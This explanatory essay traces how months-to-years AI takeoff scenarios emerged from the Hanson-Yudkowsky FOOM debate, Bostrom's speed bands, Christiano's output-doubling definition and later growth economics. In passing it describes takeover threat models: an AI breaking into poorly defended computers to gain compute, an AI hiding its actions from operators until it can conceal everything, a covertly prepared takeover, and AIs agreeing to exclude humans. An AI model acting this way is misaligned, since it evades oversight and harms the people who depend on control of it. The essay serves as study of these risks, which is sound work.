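# How months-to-years AI takeoff scenarios grew out of the FOOM debate

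## The 2008 FOOM debate and its two speeds

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from hours to decades. Length is separate from the *timeline*, the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Someone can consistently expect human-level AI in 2080 and a one-week takeoff, or human-level AI next year and a thirty-year takeoff. Estimates of length also depend on where people put the start and the end, and people in this field have often put them in different places without noticing. Between the extremes is an intermediate tempo, which for a long time was named but little developed, in which a takeoff, or a loss of human control over AI, unfolds over months to a few years.

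The argument behind FOOM is older than the term. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more in turn, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good's premises don't determine how fast this would happen. Each machine could take ten years to design a slightly better successor, or a hundred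 successors could follow in an afternoon.

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would take off. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They traded posts for several weeks on a blog they both wrote for, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to LessWrong, they held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the live debate. "FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast, local rise in one AI system's capability through self-improvement.

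Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

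### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) found that a combination of three exponential curves describes estimates of world output since two million BC reasonably well. Each curve is a growth mode, an era in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and the three modes are hunting, farming and industry. According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, growth sped up about 250-fold when farming arrived and about 60-fold when industry did. The industrial economy doubles in about 15 years, and the earlier doubling times can be worked out by multiplying back from that figure.

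| Growth mode | Doubling time of the world economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next mode, if the jump is 60-fold | about 3 months | 60-fold |
| Next mode, if the jump is 250-fold | about 3 weeks | 250-fold |

Hanson published the forecast for general readers in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He asked what would follow if a new transition resembled the last two. In the passage that Econlib (2008) excerpted, growth speeds up between 60- and 250-fold and the world economy comes to double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those multipliers would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months, so the printed range is about three times faster than they allow. During the debate he used a looser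 figure, growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's, or a doubling every five days to eight weeks.

The next mode would be very fast under any of these figures. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The industrial economy would need 180 years for the same twelve doublings. Even at the slowest rate, a doubling every three months, the economy would grow as much in one year as it would in sixty years at its present rate.

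Hanson expected growth to come in distinct modes because of two opposing effects. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. These effects usually balance into steady exponential growth, and occasionally a new technology makes enough new ideas available to shift the whole economy to a faster exponential. Hanson thought human-level machine intelligence would do this, and he expected it to arrive as whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular scanned human brain closely enough to do that person's work.

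In his scenario, few investors would fund a brain emulation project with a 1% chance of success at a cost of a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups would try once the cost dropped below a billion. Most would fail within a decade. The first to succeed would lead its rivals by not much more than a year, since there are only so many ways to emulate a brain and any success would attract heavy investment. The leader would then cut running costs by several orders of magnitude, quickly at first and then with increasing difficulty, and start selling. Regulators and customers might take "months or years" to accept the product. After that, large numbers of emulated engineers running faster than human speed would work on computer chips and on emulation itself, and the economy would settle into its new mode. Nearly every duration in this scenario falls between a few months and a few years.

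Hanson knew that two jumps are not much to extrapolate from, particularly when one was four times the size of the other. In a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Yudkowsky, he complained that the magazine had made his opening too bold. It had him expecting a discontinuity, while his draft said the economy "may follow" one. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability between a quarter and a half.

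Yudkowsky objected to the method. Every data point in the series comes from a world in which human brains did the inventing, at a constant speed and with a constant design. Extending the curve past the point where faster and better-designed minds take over the inventing assumes that it will hold even though the process that produced it has changed. That is a fair reason to distrust the number, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no replacement for it. He thought his own view was strong enough to predict that things would speed up, but too weak to predict by how much.

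### UberTool, Engelbart and the spread of gains

Hanson challenged the idea that one project could far outpace the rest of the world by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to use each generation of tools to build the next, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. If the plan sounds absurd for a tool company, he asked, why would it be reasonable for an AI project?

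He then gave the closest real example he knew. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team built a working hypertext system, and in a single demonstration in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and networked documents. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century, understood its purpose earlier than almost anyone, and led a skilled group that followed exactly the UberTool plan. But the group never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

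Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so no single team can produce them all. He had made the general point in a 1999 essay on what he called dreams of autarky. People who imagine the future keep picturing self-sufficient units, he argued, but real economies have grown more interdependent, so an advance in one place depends on advances nearly everywhere else. On this view, a group that isolates itself to keep its secrets loses access to most of what would improve it.

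This also fits a historical pattern. Life left non-life behind completely, and humans did much the same to chimpanzees, but farmers and industrialists gained far smaller leads over their neighbours. Hanson attributed the difference to leakage, since a neighbouring tribe can copy a farm but a chimpanzee cannot copy a human innovation. On this reasoning, innovations should also leak between AI projects staffed by people, who change jobs and buy from the same suppliers.

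Shulman pressed Hanson on this, arguing that if the first successful project emulates people who share an ideology, it can make millions of copies with the same aims, which solves the usual problem of holding a conspiracy together. He added that companies and armies do keep technical secrets for months, and that a government that understood the stakes would nationalise the project. Hanson answered that he had never denied that secrets get kept, only claimed that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. He also said that copies of one person would probably quarrel as twins do, though neither man had much evidence about how copies would behave.

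The Engelbart example is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI, and his underlying objection is sound, because Engelbart's tools changed what his engineers could do at a desk but didn't change their brains. The example shows that a weak feedback loop failed to produce runaway improvement, but a strong one could still produce it.

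### Recursion and the uranium pile

Yudkowsky's case depended on how strong the self-improvement loop could get. He divided the history of problem-solving into layers. Natural selection built brains, brains accumulated knowledge, and people used that knowledge to make things. Brains hardly changed over the period of human civilisation. Scientists learned a great deal, but they never rewrote the brain circuitry they learned with.

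An AI could improve itself through ordinary engineering work. Suppose somebody asks a capable AI to invent a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start the next task with a better memory.

In mathematical terms, Yudkowsky replaced one kind of equation with another. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gets a fixed sum each year, so the total grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. An investor who reinvests the interest earns returns proportional to the total, *dy/dt = my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y = e^(mt)*. If the same feedback is added to something that already grows exponentially, such as computing power whose designers themselves run on the computers, a simple version of the equation is *dy/dt = e^y*. Its solution, *y = −ln(C − t)*, goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky did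 not take the infinity literally and doubted that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to show why the future need not resemble the past once this feedback begins.

His physical illustration was the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the last control rod drawn out far enough, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run. This growth required no abrupt change in the bricks,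 and at a *k* of 0.9994 the reaction in the same pile would have died out.

Yudkowsky thought AI would behave in a similar way, with each improvement triggering either more than one further improvement or less than one. He gave examples of the second case. An optimising compiler that recompiles itself speeds up only once. EURISKO, an AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stalled. He expected AI to either flatline or FOOM. A smooth, moderate rise, he argued, would require diminishing returns to balance the feedback almost exactly, a slim possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

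The reactor supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew from it. Growth happens if *k* exceeds 1, but its speed also depends on the *generation time*, the time that one round of the cycle takes. At *k* = 1.0006 a doubling needs about 1,155 rounds, so Fermi's two minutes imply rounds of about a tenth of a second. (They were that long partly because some neutrons emerge only after a delay, as fission products decay.) With the same *k*, a doubling would take 48 days if each round lasted an hour, and a little over three years if each lasted a day. So the keyhole argument, even if one accepts it whole, rules out a gentle curve but doesn't determine how long the growth would take.

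The same thing happens in the simplest runaway model, which is still the clearest demonstration that "hours" and "years" can describe the same curve. Suppose computing power doubles every eighteen months while human engineers do the research, and then the computers take over the research, so that each doubling halves the time to the next. The steps take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to three years. After ten doublings, about one day remains. The takeoff lasts three years when timed from the start, but seems to happen overnight to someone who sees only the last stretch. Yudkowsky had asked a version of this question in 1996, but by 2008 he thought it horribly naive, since research does not reduce to processor speed.

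Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Evolution got from chimpanzees to humans with a brain about three times larger, and there was no sign that each step was harder than the last, so he inferred that returns do not diminish sharply below the human level. He also thought the many visible flaws in human thinking suggested that there was room for improvement above that level. Hanson did not see how this second point followed, and replied that anyone can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

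Yudkowsky also considered hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cluster, and gains thousands of times more computing power. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such a system improve only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five. Any further speedup would have to come from the improvements compounding afterwards, which was the point in dispute.

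In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he and Hanson placed at the end of the collected volume. In it he asks about the returns on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much additional mental capacity a mind gains from working on its own hardware or algorithms, and whether that return holds up as the easy improvements run out. This is *k* again, expressed as a return on investment. It was a better question than either man had asked in 2008 because evidence could in principle answer it.

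Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells one exchange from the report, a half-imaginary argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Minds running a million times faster than human ones would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky asked whether their next generation of computer hardware would still take eighteen months. Eighteen months divided by a million is 47 seconds, but the retelling adds that other inputs would dominate at that scale. If thinking takes almost no time, the length of each round depends on the slowest other step, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. Yudkowsky used the historical record to argue for a lower bound on the returns, but that bound can't be converted into weeks or years without a figure for the length of a round.

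### Why one system would pull ahead

A strong loop could in principle run through a whole industry at once. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why it would stay inside one system.

AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing. A programmer starting a new one might download a database of examples, but could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in, because each design represented what it had learned in its own way. Yudkowsky expected the same barrier between advanced AIs. He thought changes to source code would be even harder to share, because a system can modify itself far more easily than it can sell the modification to a system with a different design. AIs able to translate each other's improvements would already be able to do AI research, and he thought the takeoff would have begun somewhere by then.

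A lead matters more when research moves faster. In a thought experiment, emulated researchers run ten thousand times faster than people, so they do about a year of work in fifty minutes. A group that discovers how to think 50% faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do, has most of a working year to find the next improvement. If each improvement had to wait for a new factory, the same lead would matter little.

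Hanson thought the shortage of sharing in 2008 came from academic AI, where researchers get more credit for new designs than for compatible ones. Commercial software converges on standards, and people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that build on each other's work. He separated a system's *architecture*, its few most basic design choices, from its *content*, the many small, modular things it knows. If AI improves mostly by gathering content, the whole sector can grow very quickly without one project leaving the others behind. FOOM requires architecture to matter more than content, and a great many architectural discoveries to come close together. In AI research, Hanson saw a few old architectural ideas being combined in new ways. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near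 enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be dangerous even without a single winner. He argued that even if AIs traded improvements freely, none of the improvements would fit a human brain, and people would be like a country in which nobody can invest. He also argued that a community of AIs could advance together and agree to exclude humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to wreck those institutions to rob people. This disagreement does not depend on how long takeoff lasts.

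### How far apart the two speeds were

The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected do not read as a dispute between fast and slow takeoff, although people who know the debate second-hand tend to remember it that way.

Yudkowsky stated his timescale most firmly on 1 December 2008, when he defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In the same post he said that most critics of the scenario object to the speed, but that Hanson had objected to the word "local". Hanson agreed six days later, writing that historical trends suggest watching for a transition of several years to a much faster growth rate, that Yudkowsky's postulated growth seemed much faster still, and that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". Yudkowsky summarized the opposing view as a whole economy of AIs and their owners going through a collective FOOM, along a compound-interest curve like today's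 but with a substantially shorter doubling time. Elsewhere he put that doubling time at a month instead of sixteen years, and he never described Hanson as expecting slow change.

Yudkowsky's estimate also widened as the exchange went on. When Hanson wrote on 10 December of an AI growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this did not sound right, except perhaps for the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested "some number of years" to push an AI up to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement from there to nanotechnology, then more. A day later, in a list of positions he stated without defending, he said that the core argument does not require a week and that a two-year FOOM would still support it. His reason was that everything from a week to a century is a narrow window when counted in computer operations. A processor running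 at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years.

Hanson immediately saw the practical difference. If a FOOM took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The exchange ended there, after three sentences. It raised most of the questions that make an intermediate speed worth studying: what outsiders would notice, when they would notice it, and what they could do in the remaining months. Neither man pursued these questions. Hanson thought the scenario too unlikely to deserve the effort. Yudkowsky thought the work that mattered was giving the AI safe goals, which had to happen before the takeoff, however long it lasted.

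The durations overlap. Hanson expected a transition that "would take a few years at most" into an economy that doubles in weeks. Yudkowsky expected some years of human-led work, followed by a rise that might last hours or might last two years. But Hanson was measuring the output of the world economy and Yudkowsky the abilities of one system, which could in principle become overwhelming before output changed at all, so the overlap doesn't mean they agreed. They differed much more on who would take part in the rise, and how much warning everyone else would get, than on how many months it would take.

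Later retellings have exaggerated the gap between Hanson and Yudkowsky. An Astral Codex Ten essay says Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions, with people inventing one technology after another over decades or centuries. It says Yudkowsky expected the change to take a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". The description of Yudkowsky is accurate, including the clause about the starting point. The description of Hanson has some basis in what he wrote. He guessed that brain emulation was two to six decades away, and in the 1999 essay he had suggested that software might slowly get smarter for a long time before any single program could pass for human. But those remarks concern the timeline, the wait before human-level machines exist. He expected what happens afterwards to take a few years, so "decades or centuries" is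 too slow by a factor of ten or more. The essay discusses Hanson only as background to its main subject, a later argument between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

### Bostrom's three bands

In 2014, six years after the debate, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the intermediate speed a name and a duration in *Superintelligence*, the most widely read book on the subject. He separates the question of when a takeoff might begin from the question of how fast it would be, and sorts takeoff speeds into three bands. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days.

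Bostrom distinguished the bands by what people could do in them. A slow takeoff leaves time to try new policies, train experts and build new institutions. A fast one leaves hardly any time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. In a moderate takeoff, people have some chance to respond, but not much time to analyse the situation, test approaches or solve hard coordination problems. They could not set up new political systems or security protocols in time, but they could use existing ones. Bostrom expected turbulence as governments and companies competed for advantage. He thought a fast takeoff would probably put one project well ahead of the others, a slow one would probably leave several competing, and a moderate one could do either.

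These remarks are sensible but few. He spent most of his analysis on the explosive case, since he judged a slow takeoff improbable and thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. He expressed the speed of improvement as "optimization power" (the effort and skill going into the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). He gave reasons why optimization power might rise sharply once the AI does most of the work on itself, and why recalcitrance might be low, including stocks of computing power and written knowledge that a new AI could absorb quickly. Estimating a takeoff's duration requires values for both quantities, and the book has no measurements of either. His story of an AI taking power includes a burst of self-improvement and a period of covert preparation, but no timeline in months or years.

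Hanson's transition of a few years and Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM both count as moderate in Bostrom's categories of takeoff speed. Bostrom did not work out what would slow a takeoff from days to months, or what governments and AI developers would do during those months.

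## Slow takeoff defined by economic doublings

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by the growth of world output, or gross world product, which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Bostrom had given his bands durations but had not tied the start or end of a takeoff to any statistic. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same order at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

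A loose reading of the criterion would fit almost any takeoff, because a year in which output doubles is part of some four-year period in which output at least doubles. The forecasting research group AI Impacts uses the strict reading in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which requires the longer doubling to end before the shorter one begins.

Output that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. That comes to 9% for an eight-year doubling, 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. At 3% a year, which Christiano took as the normal rate, output needs about 23 years to double. (Hanson's 15-year doubling time implies 4.7%.)

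The "slow" path is still extremely fast. The nearest precedent is China's catch-up with richer countries, during which its growth held at about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Under Christiano's criterion, the whole world would have to average more than China's peak rate for four years, and then grow even faster.

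### Why weaker AI should matter first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the best system would. He imagined very powerful AI pushing economic growth to perhaps 50% a year before anything pushes it to 100%, and guessed that the two would be years apart, rather than months or decades. In a fast takeoff, growth would instead jump from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

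He thought the real disagreement was about the period before superintelligence. He expected that by the time the strongest AI arrived, weaker AI would already have thrown the world into upheaval, and governments and companies would be paying close attention. If he was wrong, the strongest AI would arrive in a world much like that of 2018.

The first step has usually held in the history of technology, though Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He gave similar replies to the usual arguments for a fast takeoff. He argued that a worse AI would improve itself first, but more slowly, and that someone would train a smaller model before training a much larger one that might produce a leap. He also saw no reason to believe that general intelligence depends on some secret ingredient.

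The argument Christiano took most seriously was the one Yudkowsky had drawn in 2008 from the leap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021, in a transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published. He accepted that there would always be precursors but denied that their effects would be in proportion. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical and produced next to no power. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's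 value. He also argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators might do nothing at all, for fear of getting caught, and would look harmless until it could hide everything.

He also thought Christiano had explained away the gap between chimpanzees and humans too easily. Evolution produced humans by changing relatively few genes, so some small changes to a mind's design can open up many skills at once. AI developers could come across such a change too, whatever they were optimising for.

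Yudkowsky's examples show that the second step can fail, but not that it usually does. Most of them involve a single function with a sharp threshold, such as flight. A machine that almost flies is worth very little, whereas even a mediocre translator or programmer is worth something. But to meet Christiano's criterion, useful precursors must also spread through the world economy and double it before their successors arrive.

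### How many years the definition implies

The criterion fixes only the order of two events. With an assumption about the shape of growth, it also implies a number of years. The calculation that follows is an original illustration and does not come from Christiano. Suppose that output *Y* grows as

*dY/dt = kY^(1+a)*

where *k* sets the pace and *a* sets how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of *kY^a*. If *a* is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *a* is positive, the rate rises as the economy grows.

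Integrating the equation from *Y* to 2*Y* gives the time that one doubling takes:

*T = Y^(−a) · (1 − 2^(−a)) / (ka)*

Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(−a). With *a* = 1, every doubling takes half as long as the one before.

If the four-year doubling begins when output is *P*, it ends at 2*P*. The one-year doubling begins once the doubling time has fallen to a quarter of its value at *P*. Since the doubling time varies as *Y^(−a)*, this happens when output reaches 4^(1/a) · *P*. The four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins only if 4^(1/a) is at least 2, which means that *a* is at most 2. With *a* = 3, the one-year doubling begins when output is only 59% above *P*, so the takeoff counts as fast.

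The gap between the two doublings is the time output takes to climb from 2*P* to 4^(1/a) · *P*. Integrating again gives *P^(−a)* · (2^(−a) − ¼) / (*ka*). The unknown constants drop out, because the first doubling takes four years by assumption, so *P^(−a)* / (*ka*) must equal 4 / (1 − 2^(−a)). What remains depends on *a* alone:

*gap in years = (4 · 2^(−a) − 1) / (1 − 2^(−a))*

| Feedback *a* | Successive doubling times, in years | Gap between the four-year and one-year doublings | Growth in output during the gap |
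|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4, 3.4, 2.8, 2.4, 2, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 1 | about 15 years | 128-fold |
| 0.5 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | about 6 years | 8-fold |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 2 years | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4, 1 | none | none |

With moderate feedback, the definition yields a transition of a few years. If we count both doublings as well as the gap, it lasts 7 years with *a* = 1 and about 11 with *a* = 0.5. With weak feedback it lasts well over a decade, so a takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense and still fall outside the intermediate tempo. The equation also assumes that one smooth curve describes the whole period. If AI suddenly changed *k*, the economy could skip the four-year doubling whatever the value of *a*.

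### The historical test

AI Impacts asked whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would be unprecedented. It used Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double and checked whether output had ever doubled before in four times that period or less.

AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, though the records for this second case are sparse. Late in the preceding era, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The second doubling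 began at roughly the same time as farming.

The centuries after 1300 came close to being a third exception. Output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. This was only because it shrank between 1100 and 1300. Output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the pattern technically holds. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so it was slow by this test.

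A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years, though the spread of farming is something like a precedent. The test can't support much more than that, because both exceptions come from an era when a single data point covers centuries or millennia, and they may well reflect the same event. In May 2020, AI Impacts also added a note warning that the spreadsheet behind the result was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after the page's last update that September.

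### Whether output could grow that fast

Christiano's criterion assumes that output will eventually double within a year, which most economists would not assume. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the arguments on both sides. They define explosive growth as output at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, so their threshold falls between Christiano's two doubling times.

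Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth begins with the fact that firms can use profits to buy more machines, but no one can use them to produce more adult workers on demand. AI that does the work of people would remove that limit, so the economy could reinvest its output in every important input. Larger inputs would also allow more research, which makes all of them more productive. They show that this gives *dY/dt* proportional to *Y^(2−1/d)*, where *Y* is output and *d* measures returns to scale, so that doubling every input, including ideas, multiplies output by 2^*d*. If *d* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

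In the worked example's terms, *a* equals 1 − 1/*d*, which is always below 1. An economy on this curve would pass Christiano's test, with a gap of more than two years. If physical inputs have constant returns and ideas add an equal amount, *d* is 2 and the gap is about six years. This overstates the contribution of ideas, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy in which a 1% rise in research spending eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. With that figure, and the assumption that doubling research input doubles the rate of productivity growth, their fuller model gives an *a* of about 0.24 and a gap of about 15 years.

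Growth could also become explosive without further research if AI workers are cheap enough. In a simple model with constant technology, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 times the saving rate raised to the power 10/7. They estimate this cost from the computing power of the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time, and the economy would need to save about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. They say explosive growth then looks unlikely at those prices, but they expected hardware to keep getting cheaper.

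A third route needs only partial automation. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people do the rest, and the two kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other. Workers then move to the remaining tasks, and output rises about 32-fold under Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic assumptions. Spread over ten years, that is 41% a year. If people keep 25% of tasks, output rises only 8-fold, or 23% a year over the same decade. Either gain would happen only once, but it would be large enough to produce a four-year doubling.

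Bottlenecks of this kind also affect the order of events. If AI takes over a constant number of tasks each year, growth starts slowly and becomes very fast at the end, since the last tasks hold back everything else. The four-year doubling still occurs in this model. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, steady automation produces the curve from the worked example with *a* = ⅔, and about four years separate the four-year doubling from the one-year doubling, regardless of the pace of automation. But if AI speeds up its own development, automation won't be steady, and the gap shrinks.

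On the other side, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They rate five as unlikely to do so, which in their scale means a chance of 10% to 33%:

- Regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy. They doubt that it would hold for decades. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain repealed them by the 1840s.
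- Land, energy or the time needed to build things could run short. They calculate that energy use could still grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. Delays in investment of the length they think likely would cut growth to about 60% of the rate in a model without delays.
- Automation could take so long that its effects spread out. A 10,000-fold increase over 80 years is only about 12% a year. They think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay.
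- AI could prove too unreliable or too hard to control for companies to use it without human supervision, which would leave people as the bottleneck.
- Official statistics could miss the growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu give each of the other four objections a 1% to 10% chance of blocking explosive growth. These objections are that research might prove harder than expected, that people might insist on goods and services from other people, that earlier inventions such as electricity did not speed up growth, and that physical limits might bind. If all nine objections were independent, and each had the middle value of its range, the chance of explosive growth would be only about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about even, given AI that can do most or all human work this century, because they think the objections tend to fail together. AIs able to get around one bottleneck, they argue,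 can probably get around others.

Much depends on that correlation, and leading growth economists don't accept the optimism it supports. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, break down past growth in the United States task by task. They find that machines' productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers', so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines. But tasks are like links in a chain, and the weakest ones limit output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which everything improves as computer chips have, growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits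 to economic growth* (2026). At that rate output doubles in just under six years, so by Christiano's measure neither a slow nor a fast takeoff would have happened yet.

Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because they expect automation to come earlier than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, which economic history can't settle.

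### When AI reaches the economy late

AI could also improve gradually for years while output barely moved. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. The AI part starts tiny but grows much faster. It doesn't show on a graph of total output until it is nearly as large as everything else. Total output then shoots up, so the economy goes through a fast takeoff even though the technology advanced smoothly.

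Christiano replied with a calculation that shows where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. It assumes that AI can fully replace people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so over those four years the total grew from 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

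If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins sooner, when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then grown by only about 50% in the preceding four years, or somewhat more if human output also grows at its ordinary rate, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's definition. It counts as fast even though AI output takes about five years to rise from 0.2% of human output to twice human output, with no sudden jump.

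Christiano had originally given a fast takeoff by his own criterion a 30% chance. In this reply he raised it to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in scenarios that only narrowly met the criterion. He thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but listed several things that would slow its effect. People and AIs produce more together than they would separately. Factories and computers accumulate more slowly than AI labour. Part of AI's recent growth also came from rising investment, which can't rise at the same pace forever. He also considered things that could speed up AI's effect, in particular the possibility that companies would put half of all AI labour into improving AI.

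That last possibility makes the answer depend on how statisticians measure output. An AI that spends a year designing its successor produces something very valuable that has no market price, so statisticians might record almost nothing. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* includes Christiano's concession that some ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff and other plausible ways a slow one. He expected AI revenue to matter most. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, the takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how investors valued the AI that companies were still developing.

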